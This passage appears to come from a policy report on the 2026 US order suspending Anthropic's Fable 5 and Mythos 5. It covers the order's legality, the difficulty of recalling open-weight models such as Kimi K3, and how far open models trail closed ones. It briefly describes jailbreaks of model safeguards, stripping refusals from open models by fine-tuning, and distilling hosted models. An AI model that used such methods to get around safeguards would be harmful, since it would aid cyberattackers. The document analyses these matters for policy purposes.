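That would justify controlling some answers, but most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter named the models without specifying a type of answer or the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. Rozenshtein's argument might therefore support a more carefully written order better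 than it supports this one.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported. One of its arguments relied on protections for the free exchange of information.

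Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm. The case apparently ended without a ruling on whether hosted use is an export. The government could therefore send another developer a similar letter, and might again lift it before a judge ruled on whether it was lawful. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

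### The letter as an emergency listing

The letter took effect within hours, whereas the first temporary order on nitazenes came four months after its notice. The letter was faster partly because Commerce skipped steps that the DEA has to follow, such as giving thirty days' notice and publishing its findings. Commerce also acted on a danger that had not yet caused known harm. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

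The order named only two models and left the rest of Anthropic's range alone, but it affected far more people than the foreigners Commerce restricted. Americans lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating them. Rozenshtein also warned that restricting Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

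Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks out most of US laboratories' own engineers, citing a foreign-born share of up to 70 per cent among technical staff at the leading laboratories. But many foreign-born engineers are presumably citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, so the share locked out was probably lower.

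Lutnick gave little justification for the order. He wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Bloomberg found nothing in the letter to explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

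The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic has the most to gain from these results, but other laboratories could repeat the tests if they had Amazon's report.

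Even if Anthropic's figures were right, officials had some reason to worry. The model still had dangerous skills behind its safeguards, and one successful jailbreak might lead to a worse one. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of attack skills. But the same worries could apply to any capable model with imperfect safeguards, and Commerce applied the order only to Anthropic.

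Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes the original decision harder to understand, unless officials had evidence they did not share.

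The new classifier may also have done little for security. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends that request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. More harmless requests from programmers are now flagged than before, so ordinary users may be bearing most of the burden.

The order's clearest defect was its lack of an end date. Temporary drug orders and BIS's 0Y521 listings expire unless officials extend them, but Lutnick's letter would have stayed in force until he withdrew it. Officials also gave different accounts of what would end it. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Others told Anthropic that the controls would end once the government's concerns were addressed (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).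 The four House members asked for specific criteria.

The order did not last long, probably because both sides wanted a settlement. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a long ban might have shaken confidence in the US AI industry. A deadline would have been a better safeguard, since the next company might have less bargaining power or worse relations with officials. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the worrying capabilities in technical terms and list them under 0Y521. The same published rule would then apply to every developer, and the listing would expire.

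Users had no time to prepare. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Companies that had built it into their products had to find and redirect every tool that called the model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised. Switching to Opus 4.8 would have been an inconvenience for many of them. Legion described its losses as "existential", though it had an obvious reason to stress them in court.

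Security teams may have lost more. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter about the order. According to the law firm Steptoe, they argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

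Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lasting harm is lost trust, because foreign customers have learned that the US government can cut them off overnight. They point to competitors that quickly advertised alternatives free of US control, including the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day. These rivals evidently saw an opportunity, but their advertising doesn't show how many customers left.

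### Why it took only hours, and what it could not undo

The shutdown was quick because Anthropic controlled all access to the models. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so other companies may have owned some of the machines running it. But these were a few large US firms working with Anthropic, which could cut off access through all of them. Commerce did not need to find users, seize computers or persuade another government to help.

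Legal force also mattered. Anthropic had already turned down a request to withdraw the model, but it complied with the letter within hours even though it thought it was wrong.

No order could take back what the public had obtained from Fable 5 in three days of use, including saved answers. Anyone who had found a software flaw with its help still knew about the flaw. Amazon's researchers also still knew the jailbreak, and others might discover it for themselves.

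Anthropic had one way to limit this damage. It keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it could search those records for other people who had used the same technique. It could then close their accounts or warn the owners of the vulnerable software.

### If Fable 5's weights had been public

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June, and a letter to Anthropic would not have affected those copies. Anthropic could still have shut down its own service, but that would mainly have cut off people who hadn't downloaded the model.

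The dispute also could not have ended as it did. A new classifier would have had no effect on copies that people ran themselves, and the government could not have restored access to trusted organisations first and everyone else later. Anthropic would have had much less to negotiate over, because neither side could have brought the model back under control.

The June case offers little evidence on whether listing an open-weight model could still work if the order were directed at the companies that host it. Commerce dealt with one developer, which controlled access to its model, had a great deal to lose and obeyed. Such an order would have to cover many companies, some of them abroad.

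The law would also apply differently. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, but once a developer publishes them, the exception for widely disseminated software may exempt them. Commerce would therefore have its strongest legal case and its best practical chance of stopping the spread before publication. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but did not issue its order until three days after release.

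## Withdrawing a model whose weights are public

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a US site where developers share AI models, late on the evening of 27 July 2026, Beijing time. Within 30 minutes K3 led the site's list of trending models with more than 4,000 likes, and Hugging Face's chief executive called it the fastest growth of any release so far, according to *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社). Cloud and chip companies in China, Europe and the United States announced support for the model the same day.

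The order against Fable 5 came after three days. An equally quick order against K3 would have been too late to contain the copies.

### How the copies multiply

Download figures give some idea of how widely public models have spread. National Law Review reports that the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had passed one billion downloads by mid-2026. A US government evaluation found that downloads of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. These figures don't show how many people hold a copy. Automated systems inflate the count by downloading the same file repeatedly, while anyone who has a model can pass it on without adding to the count.

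Some people put unchanged copies on other sites, known as mirrors, while others alter the model before sharing it. Some compress it by storing each of its numbers less precisely. Users had posted repackaged versions of K3 soon after its release (Raymond, 2026, *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*). Others train a model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and publish the result under a new name. Qwen alone is the base of roughly 40 per cent of the new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review.

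An authority that lists one open-weight model therefore has to deal with a growing family of files. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the original developer's restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself.)

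Investigators can compare a derivative's weights with those of known models to infer which one it came from, or look for a hidden mark that the developer placed in the original. A determined person can defeat both methods, but they would still help an authority find the many derivatives that nobody has tried to disguise.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta made the best-known attempt to pull back weights in 2023, for its own LLaMA language models. It announced the four models on 24 February and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other.

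Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA to sites including Hugging Face and GitHub. GitHub disabled a project that let people download the weights with a single command. The notices made LLaMA harder for casual users to find, but did not affect the BitTorrent copies, which had no central server to shut down.

Meanwhile, developers kept building on LLaMA. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run a compressed version of the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook. Three days later, a Stanford group presented Alpaca, the same small model fine-tuned, for less than $600, to follow instructions. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, but by then other people had the fine-tuning method and the weights. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for public download.

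Meta at least had a legal basis for seeking removal, because it claimed copyright in the files and had not allowed the public to copy them. Moonshot has licensed everyone to download K3, so a government that wanted the files removed couldn't rely on Moonshot's copyright and would need a legal power of its own.

### The sites that hold the files

Hugging Face could probably take K3 down within hours of a valid order, and most people would then lose the easiest way to get it. According to *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es, a site like this decides what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploaded files and who may have access. Tse and colleagues regard such platforms, and the companies that deploy models, as the main means of control left after release.

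Large files take time to download, which would make withdrawal a little easier. K3's weights are about 1.4 terabytes and take about 31 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, so a very fast order could stop some home downloads before they finished. But a company with a ten-gigabit line needs about 20 minutes, and the organisations with enough hardware to run K3 are the most likely to have such a line. A small model of four gigabytes takes only about five minutes to download over the 100-megabit home connection.

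After a takedown, people could turn to BitTorrent or to ModelScope, a Chinese site that also distributes models. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies but would drive dangerous models underground.

Some users would give up at that point, since a file from a stranger may contain malicious code or a sabotaged model. This risk is a weaker deterrent for exact copies than for derivatives. Anyone can check an exact copy against the original files' fingerprints if a list of them survives, but derivatives usually lack a trusted original to compare with.

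### Companies that run the model for others

For a model as large as K3, cloud companies matter more than download sites. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites a Reuters report that most users were unlikely to run the model themselves because the hardware costs so much. They can instead send questions to a company that runs it. Moonshot's own service charges $3 per million tokens (word fragments) that a user sends and $15 per million that the model writes.

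Many of the companies that supported K3 on the first day are subject to US law. The American ones include Baseten and Fireworks, which run models for customers, and Cursor and Cognition, which built K3 into their programming tools. By the end of August, NVIDIA also had K3 in its online catalogue. An order to these companies could remove K3 from much of the US market in a day, and they would have strong reasons to obey.

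But Nebius, which also offered K3 immediately, is based in Amsterdam. Alibaba announced that it would sell access to the model through its cloud, and Huawei announced that its Ascend chips could run it. A customer whose US provider dropped K3 could open an account with Alibaba or Moonshot, unless those companies refused foreign customers or the customer's own government blocked their services.

The legal instrument also matters. After White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what US firms may supply to it (Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). That could cut Moonshot off from American chips and software, but it wouldn't by itself forbid an American company to run a model that Moonshot had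 already released. Making US firms liable for hosting Chinese models, another reported option described in Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), fits the problem better.

Even a well-aimed order to cloud companies would leave a gap. A company that runs K3 for its customers can stop doing so, but customers can also rent bare machines and load the model themselves, and providers do not normally look at what customers load. Closing this gap would require providers to check who their customers are and perhaps what they run, which would intrude on many people who had never used the listed model.

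Commercial users are the easiest group to reach, and most would probably remove a listed model from their products quickly. This would prevent some misuse, because criminals can abuse a product such as a programming tool as easily as a cloud account. Otherwise, removal would mainly affect people with lawful purposes, as Amodei argued about a ban on business use. An authority that counted how many companies had dropped a model would be measuring compliance, and could infer little from the count about how much misuse had stopped.

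### What it takes to run the weights

If someone has a copy of a model but no provider will help them run it, the remaining barrier is hardware. To run at a useful speed, the model's weights have to fit in the machine's memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. At four bits each, a model with eight billion parameters takes up four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, so a listing can do little about it once the file is public.

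K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the weights alone at about 1.4 terabytes. Raymond estimates that running K3 at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen (roughly a million dollars). An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the usual server with eight of them cannot hold all the weights.

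Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. That figure is for efficient operation, which matters to a company serving many customers at once. A small group that only needs the model for itself can accept a slower and less economical system, so Raymond's figure is the better guide to what an attacker would need.

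A patient user could manage with less. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page puts the active share at 104 billion parameters, or about 52 gigabytes at four bits each. Someone could keep the rest on a fast disk and load each part when it is needed. At seven gigabytes a second, that would take around seven seconds per token, and a 500-word answer would take over an hour. This would be nearly useless for a long cyberattack that needs thousands of steps, but it might be tolerable for someone with a few questions about biology.

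In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert guessed that a still larger model, of the Claude Mythos class, might have around eight trillion parameters and need something like 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat these numbers as ground truth, since Anthropic has not published the model's size. He concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. He also stressed that a leading model depends on surrounding tools and software that the weights do not include.

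The daily price is a smaller obstacle than the number of chips suggests. Lambert's estimate works out at about $100 per chip per day, so sixteen chips for K3 would cost about $1,600 a day, though H200s would probably cost more than H100s. A criminal group that expects to earn millions from ransom payments can afford that for weeks. It would have more trouble finding someone willing to rent it the machines, or hiding what it was using them for. The strength of the hardware barrier therefore depends largely on the checks that cloud companies make.

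Those checks have a poor record so far. Truth on the Market recounts US officials' allegation that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a growing grey market and more efficient software have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, so an attacker could run one on chips that evade the controls in quantities too small for a developer's needs.

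### Smaller versions weaken the barrier

In 2023, compression let people run LLaMA on a laptop instead of research servers. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding the weights to four bits cuts the memory needed by three-quarters, usually with a modest loss of quality.

Compression alone won't make K3 small enough to run on a laptop, because most of this saving is already built in. According to Nvidia's catalogue page, Moonshot trained the model in its later stages to work with four-bit weights, so users' four-bit repackagings change the format but barely reduce the size. At two bits the model would still take up about 700 gigabytes, and at one bit 350, with a growing risk that it would no longer work well.

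Distilling K3 into a small model might come closer. The small model won't match K3 on every task, but an attacker may need only one skill. Lambert expected open-weight models to stay fairly close to the best closed ones in narrow areas such as writing and running code, while falling behind overall. If most of a dangerous skill fits into a model a hundredth of the size, needing a million-dollar system to run K3 provides very little protection. Hosts could spend an order's first weeks removing K3 while someone else was distilling the small model, which would matter more.

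Hardware improves as well. Nvidia's newer B300 chip has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice as much as the H200, so a single eight-chip server can hold K3. But new models can also be larger. In the week Anthropic announced Mythos, Lambert noted that the largest open-weight models had about one trillion parameters, and K3 nearly tripled that within months. The newest model can therefore be harder to run than its predecessors, even though any given model gets easier to run over time.

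### When the safeguards come off

When nobody supervises a copy of a model, its built-in refusals are the last protection, and they are weak. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported a test that removed safeguards from open models within minutes. According to research that Tse and colleagues review, a small amount of further training also often undoes attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

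Most people don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues divide the potential users of an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. If a professional team strips the safeguards and publishes the modified model, ordinary users can download it.

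This gives an authority a more promising target than the original model. It could list the stripped versions and require hosting sites to remove them, while leaving the original available. Defenders would keep most of what they use, although some security researchers need a model that doesn't refuse. Commey (2026) compares release policies mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* and argues that safeguards an expert can remove still have value if they deter casual misuse. Taking down stripped versions would preserve some of that value, but the takedowns would have to be repeated constantly because anyone with the original could make another stripped version.

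More durable protection has to start before training. According to Tse and colleagues, models resist later tampering much better when developers remove hazardous material from the training data than when they patch the model after training. But users can still supply the missing information when they run the model, and developers can't apply this protection to weights that are already public.

### What a recall could mean

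Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. Although the Act uses the word "request", a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

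The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. It can make the provider's promises to reduce the danger binding if the model is one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. That is an advantage over the June settlement in Washington, where Anthropic's four commitments carried no published penalty. But Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction, so it lacks the time limit that defines emergency listing.

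The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a product back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model can disable it by closing the service. A provider that has published the weights could delete its own download page, close its hosted version, ask other sites to remove their copies and tell known users to stop using the model, but it couldn't disable copies on other people's machines.

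The Commission also addresses its request to the provider, which may have the least control left over the model. Other parts of the Act help to some extent, since a company that changes a model significantly can become the provider of the new version, with duties of its own, and national authorities can order dangerous AI products off the market. A European recall of an open-weight model would therefore work mainly through the businesses that had built something with it. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that when a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to shift from the developer to everyone else who distributes or runs it.

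### Whom a late listing would still stop

Commey's model separates the day weights become public from the day a particular actor can use them. After publication, an actor gains the capability when it obtains a substitute or gets the published weights running, whichever happens first. A late listing can delay only the use of the published weights, and only for actors who don't yet have them running.

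For a model of K3's size, an order would still affect many people. Ordinary users depend almost entirely on hosts, so it would stop those unwilling to use a foreign service. It would also delay skilled developers who had a copy but only one older server. Professional teams could continue if they found a cloud company that asked few questions. The order would barely affect governments and large criminal organisations with their own machines, or users in countries that declined to take part. For a model that runs on a laptop, it would stop law-abiding companies, and people who hadn't downloaded the model yet and didn't know where else to look.

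How much misuse this would prevent depends on which of these groups the dangerous users belong to. Officials could find out a good deal by measuring:

- what share of a model's total use passes through hosts that an order can reach, including use on private machines, which OpenRouter's figures leave out;
- how many customers move to a foreign host, a mirror or a derivative when a provider drops a model, and how many simply stop;
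- the cheapest hardware on which a compressed or distilled version, with its safeguards removed, still performs the dangerous task;
- how offenders in known cases of misuse obtained and ran the model.

The last of these matters most and is probably the hardest to collect, because a model running on a private machine leaves no record with a provider. The second is easier to collect because companies also drop models for commercial reasons, and their customer records could show what happens next. An authority could also pay a team with a fixed budget and no special contacts to obtain and run a model after the main sites have removed it, and record how many days it took.

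## How much time a restriction buys before others catch up

Even if an authority could remove every copy of a model, people would eventually get the same capability elsewhere, and most would probably get it from another developer's open-weight model. Several organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. These measurements give a rough idea of how long a restriction could matter.

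### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index.

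Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of Moonshot's K3, for example, scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later with 159.4. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the average lag over several models is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

The general lag doesn't seem to be shrinking. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found in December that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days.

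A general score is less useful to an authority worried about cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills directly, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and exploiting software flaws. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest usually take an expert with ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

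The higher figure comes from longer tests, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One network has about 20 machines, and breaking into it fully takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new.

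AISI regards these longer tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few of the networks. The networks also have no defenders who notice an attack and respond. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

AISI's previous figure was six to ten months, from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. As Commey points out, there is no public breakdown of that figure by model, so outsiders can't check how much the lag has narrowed. Other estimates for hacking are similar. According to The Decoder, a Lyptus Research study with 291 tasks put the lag at about 5.7 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

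A sudden jump by a closed model could make the lag longer. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month.

Even so, open-weight models show signs of catching up. In tests by the company Vals on two simulated corporate networks, an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks, against 81 per cent for Daybreak, which OpenAI reserves for trusted partners. These figures come from a secondary account, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, and two networks are a narrow basis for comparison.

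Rival closed models can catch up much faster than open ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an AISI evaluation of 30 April in which a second developer's model scored 71.4 per cent on expert hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos. An authority could restrict that model too if its order covered more than one company.

Catching up does not always require training a new model from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company says that hacking skills developed faster than it expected and that the new model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2, and delayed releasing the weights by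 two weeks for safety work.

### Whether GLM-5.2 replaced Fable 5

Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The next day, Z.ai began offering subscribers to its coding service hosted access to GLM-5.2, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. The weights followed on 16 June. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the one-day gap reflects when Z.ai chose to launch it, not how long it takes to build a substitute.

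GLM-5.2 was also clearly weaker than Fable 5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded that week that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5 scored 60. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. So a model can be a few months behind and still be much less capable.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a similar gap in a test of office work, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Fable 5 was rated 1,587 and GLM-5.2 was rated 1,266. If the test uses the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's work would win about 86 per cent of direct comparisons with GLM-5.2's.

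For hacking, the best comparison is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has no results for Fable 5 but covers the earlier Mythos Preview. One test gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how powerful an attack the model can build. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

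Most customers who lost Fable 5 had a better substitute than GLM-5.2, because the Anthropic models that the order didn't cover, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. GLM-5.2 was more useful to people who didn't want a provider monitoring their use. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit as part of a longer task. Anyone who ran it on their own machines could also remove its safeguards.

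What counts as a substitute also depends on which capability worried officials. If it was only the jailbreak that Amazon had found, Anthropic's tests suggest that substitutes existed before the order, since weaker models could find the same flaws. GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute, however, if the worry was the underlying model's full hacking ability.

Better models arrived over the following months. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Kimi K3, whose weights were released on 27 July, matched Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index but was still below Fable 5. Counting back Amazon Ergo's 177-day lag from Raschka's December post gives 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, so Ergo had apparently caught up with Fable 5 on general ability. If the order had stayed in force, it would probably have lost much of its value within six months against anyone with the hardware to run such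 a model.

### Distillation and theft

Some people can distil a hosted model by training their own model on its answers, so they don't have to wait for another developer to match it. An order that cuts off access prevents this only if it comes before someone has saved enough answers, and a provider may not notice the copying in time if the questions come from many accounts or through resellers.

The US allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 gives some idea of the timescale. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days, three before the order and about fifteen after Anthropic restored access. If the allegation is true, either useful distillation takes very little time or it accounts for only a small part of K3's ability.

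Legal remedies against distillation are weak. @IT explains that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, so AI companies generally complain that distillation breaks their terms of service. A company can close an account for this, but that doesn't affect a model that someone has already trained.

Theft is rarer, but a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once. An order that restricts customers or bans publication doesn't stop theft.

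### When delay favours attackers

All these routes matter in Commey's model, which compares how much restriction delays attackers and defenders. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. This chance is given by the substitution rate λ (lambda), and the average wait is 1/λ years. The rate is λ_S for sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, and λ_D for defenders.

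An authority gains little time by closing a slow route to a capability while a fast one stays open. When a group has several independent routes, its overall rate of acquiring the capability is the sum of the rates for each route. Suppose an attacker would take four years on average to steal a model, a rate of 0.25 a year, and six months to get a comparable foreign one, a rate of 2 a year. The combined rate is 2.25 a year, for an average wait of 5.3 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen that wait only to six months.

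Restriction favours attackers when λ_S is greater than λ_D, in the sense that they can expect to have the capability for longer than defenders. Commey calculates each group's expected time with it as λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is that group's rate and ρ (rho) is a discount rate that makes later years count for less. In his main example, λ_S is 0.95, λ_D is 0.70 and ρ is 0.35, so attackers wait about a year on average and defenders about 17 months. Compared with immediate release, attackers lose the equivalent of 0.77 years of access and defenders lose 0.95.

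Release would not necessarily be better, because the same delay can matter more for attackers if the model is especially useful to them. Commey gives an example in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to attackers' capability because each attacker gets five times as much use from the model as each defender.

He also treats opportunistic attackers separately. They have few resources and would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but wouldn't go to much trouble for a substitute. Their substitution rate may be close to zero, so release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. This is a serious problem for the view that restriction delays the wrong people, which may be true of governments and large criminal groups but false of everyone else.

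Commey's values are assumptions, and nobody has measured either rate. The lag figures don't show which rate is higher, because an open-weight release becomes available to attackers and defenders on the same day. Attackers could gain the capability first only by using other routes, such as theft or resold access, or by putting the new model to work faster. Commey's formula leaves out releases that reach both groups at once, and this omission matters because foreign releases are probably the main source of substitutes.

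### The chance that defenders are ready in time

A temporary restriction can be valuable if defenders use the time to protect themselves. Commey models a policy in which selected defenders get a model first and everyone else gets it later. Defenders succeed if they finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

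The selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ, so they take 1/μ years on average. λ is the attackers' substitution rate, τ is the length of the restriction in years, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the restriction never ended. The second part lowers that chance because the restriction ends after τ years.

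Commey's value of 2.5 for μ means that defenders need 4.8 months on average. For attackers, the calculation assumes an average substitution time of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range of lags. That is 0.458 years, so λ is 1/0.458, or about 2.18. With no time limit, defenders win with a probability of 2.5/4.68, or about 53 per cent. With a hold of 30 days, or 0.082 years, the second part of the formula is about 0.32, and the defenders' probability of winning is about 17 per cent. The table also shows the results if defenders work twice as fast, or if attackers are as slow as in Commey's main example.

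| Length of restriction | Main example (μ = 2.5, λ = 2.18) | Faster defenders (μ = 5, λ = 2.18) | Slower attackers (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| 30 days | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| 6 months | 48% | 68% | 60% |
| 1 year | 53% | 70% | 70% |
| No limit | 53% | 70% | 72% |

These inputs are illustrative. In a 30-day hold, slowing attackers down hardly helps, because most of them wouldn't have found a substitute in that time anyway, but doubling the defenders' speed nearly doubles their chance of finishing first. In the main example, extending a hold beyond six months gains little because one side has usually finished by then. An authority that wants short holds to work should therefore focus mostly on helping defenders move quickly.

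Under the formula, the chance of success also depends on who has access during a restriction. If an order shuts out defenders along with everyone else, as the June order did at first, μ and the chance of success are both zero for any protection that depends on the model. Defenders could still make general improvements, such as installing overdue updates, but the model would give them no head start.

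Even the 17 per cent may be too high. The formula allows some defenders to finish in the first few days, but in practice they must first find a flaw, write a fix, test it and get it onto people's machines. Publishing the fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

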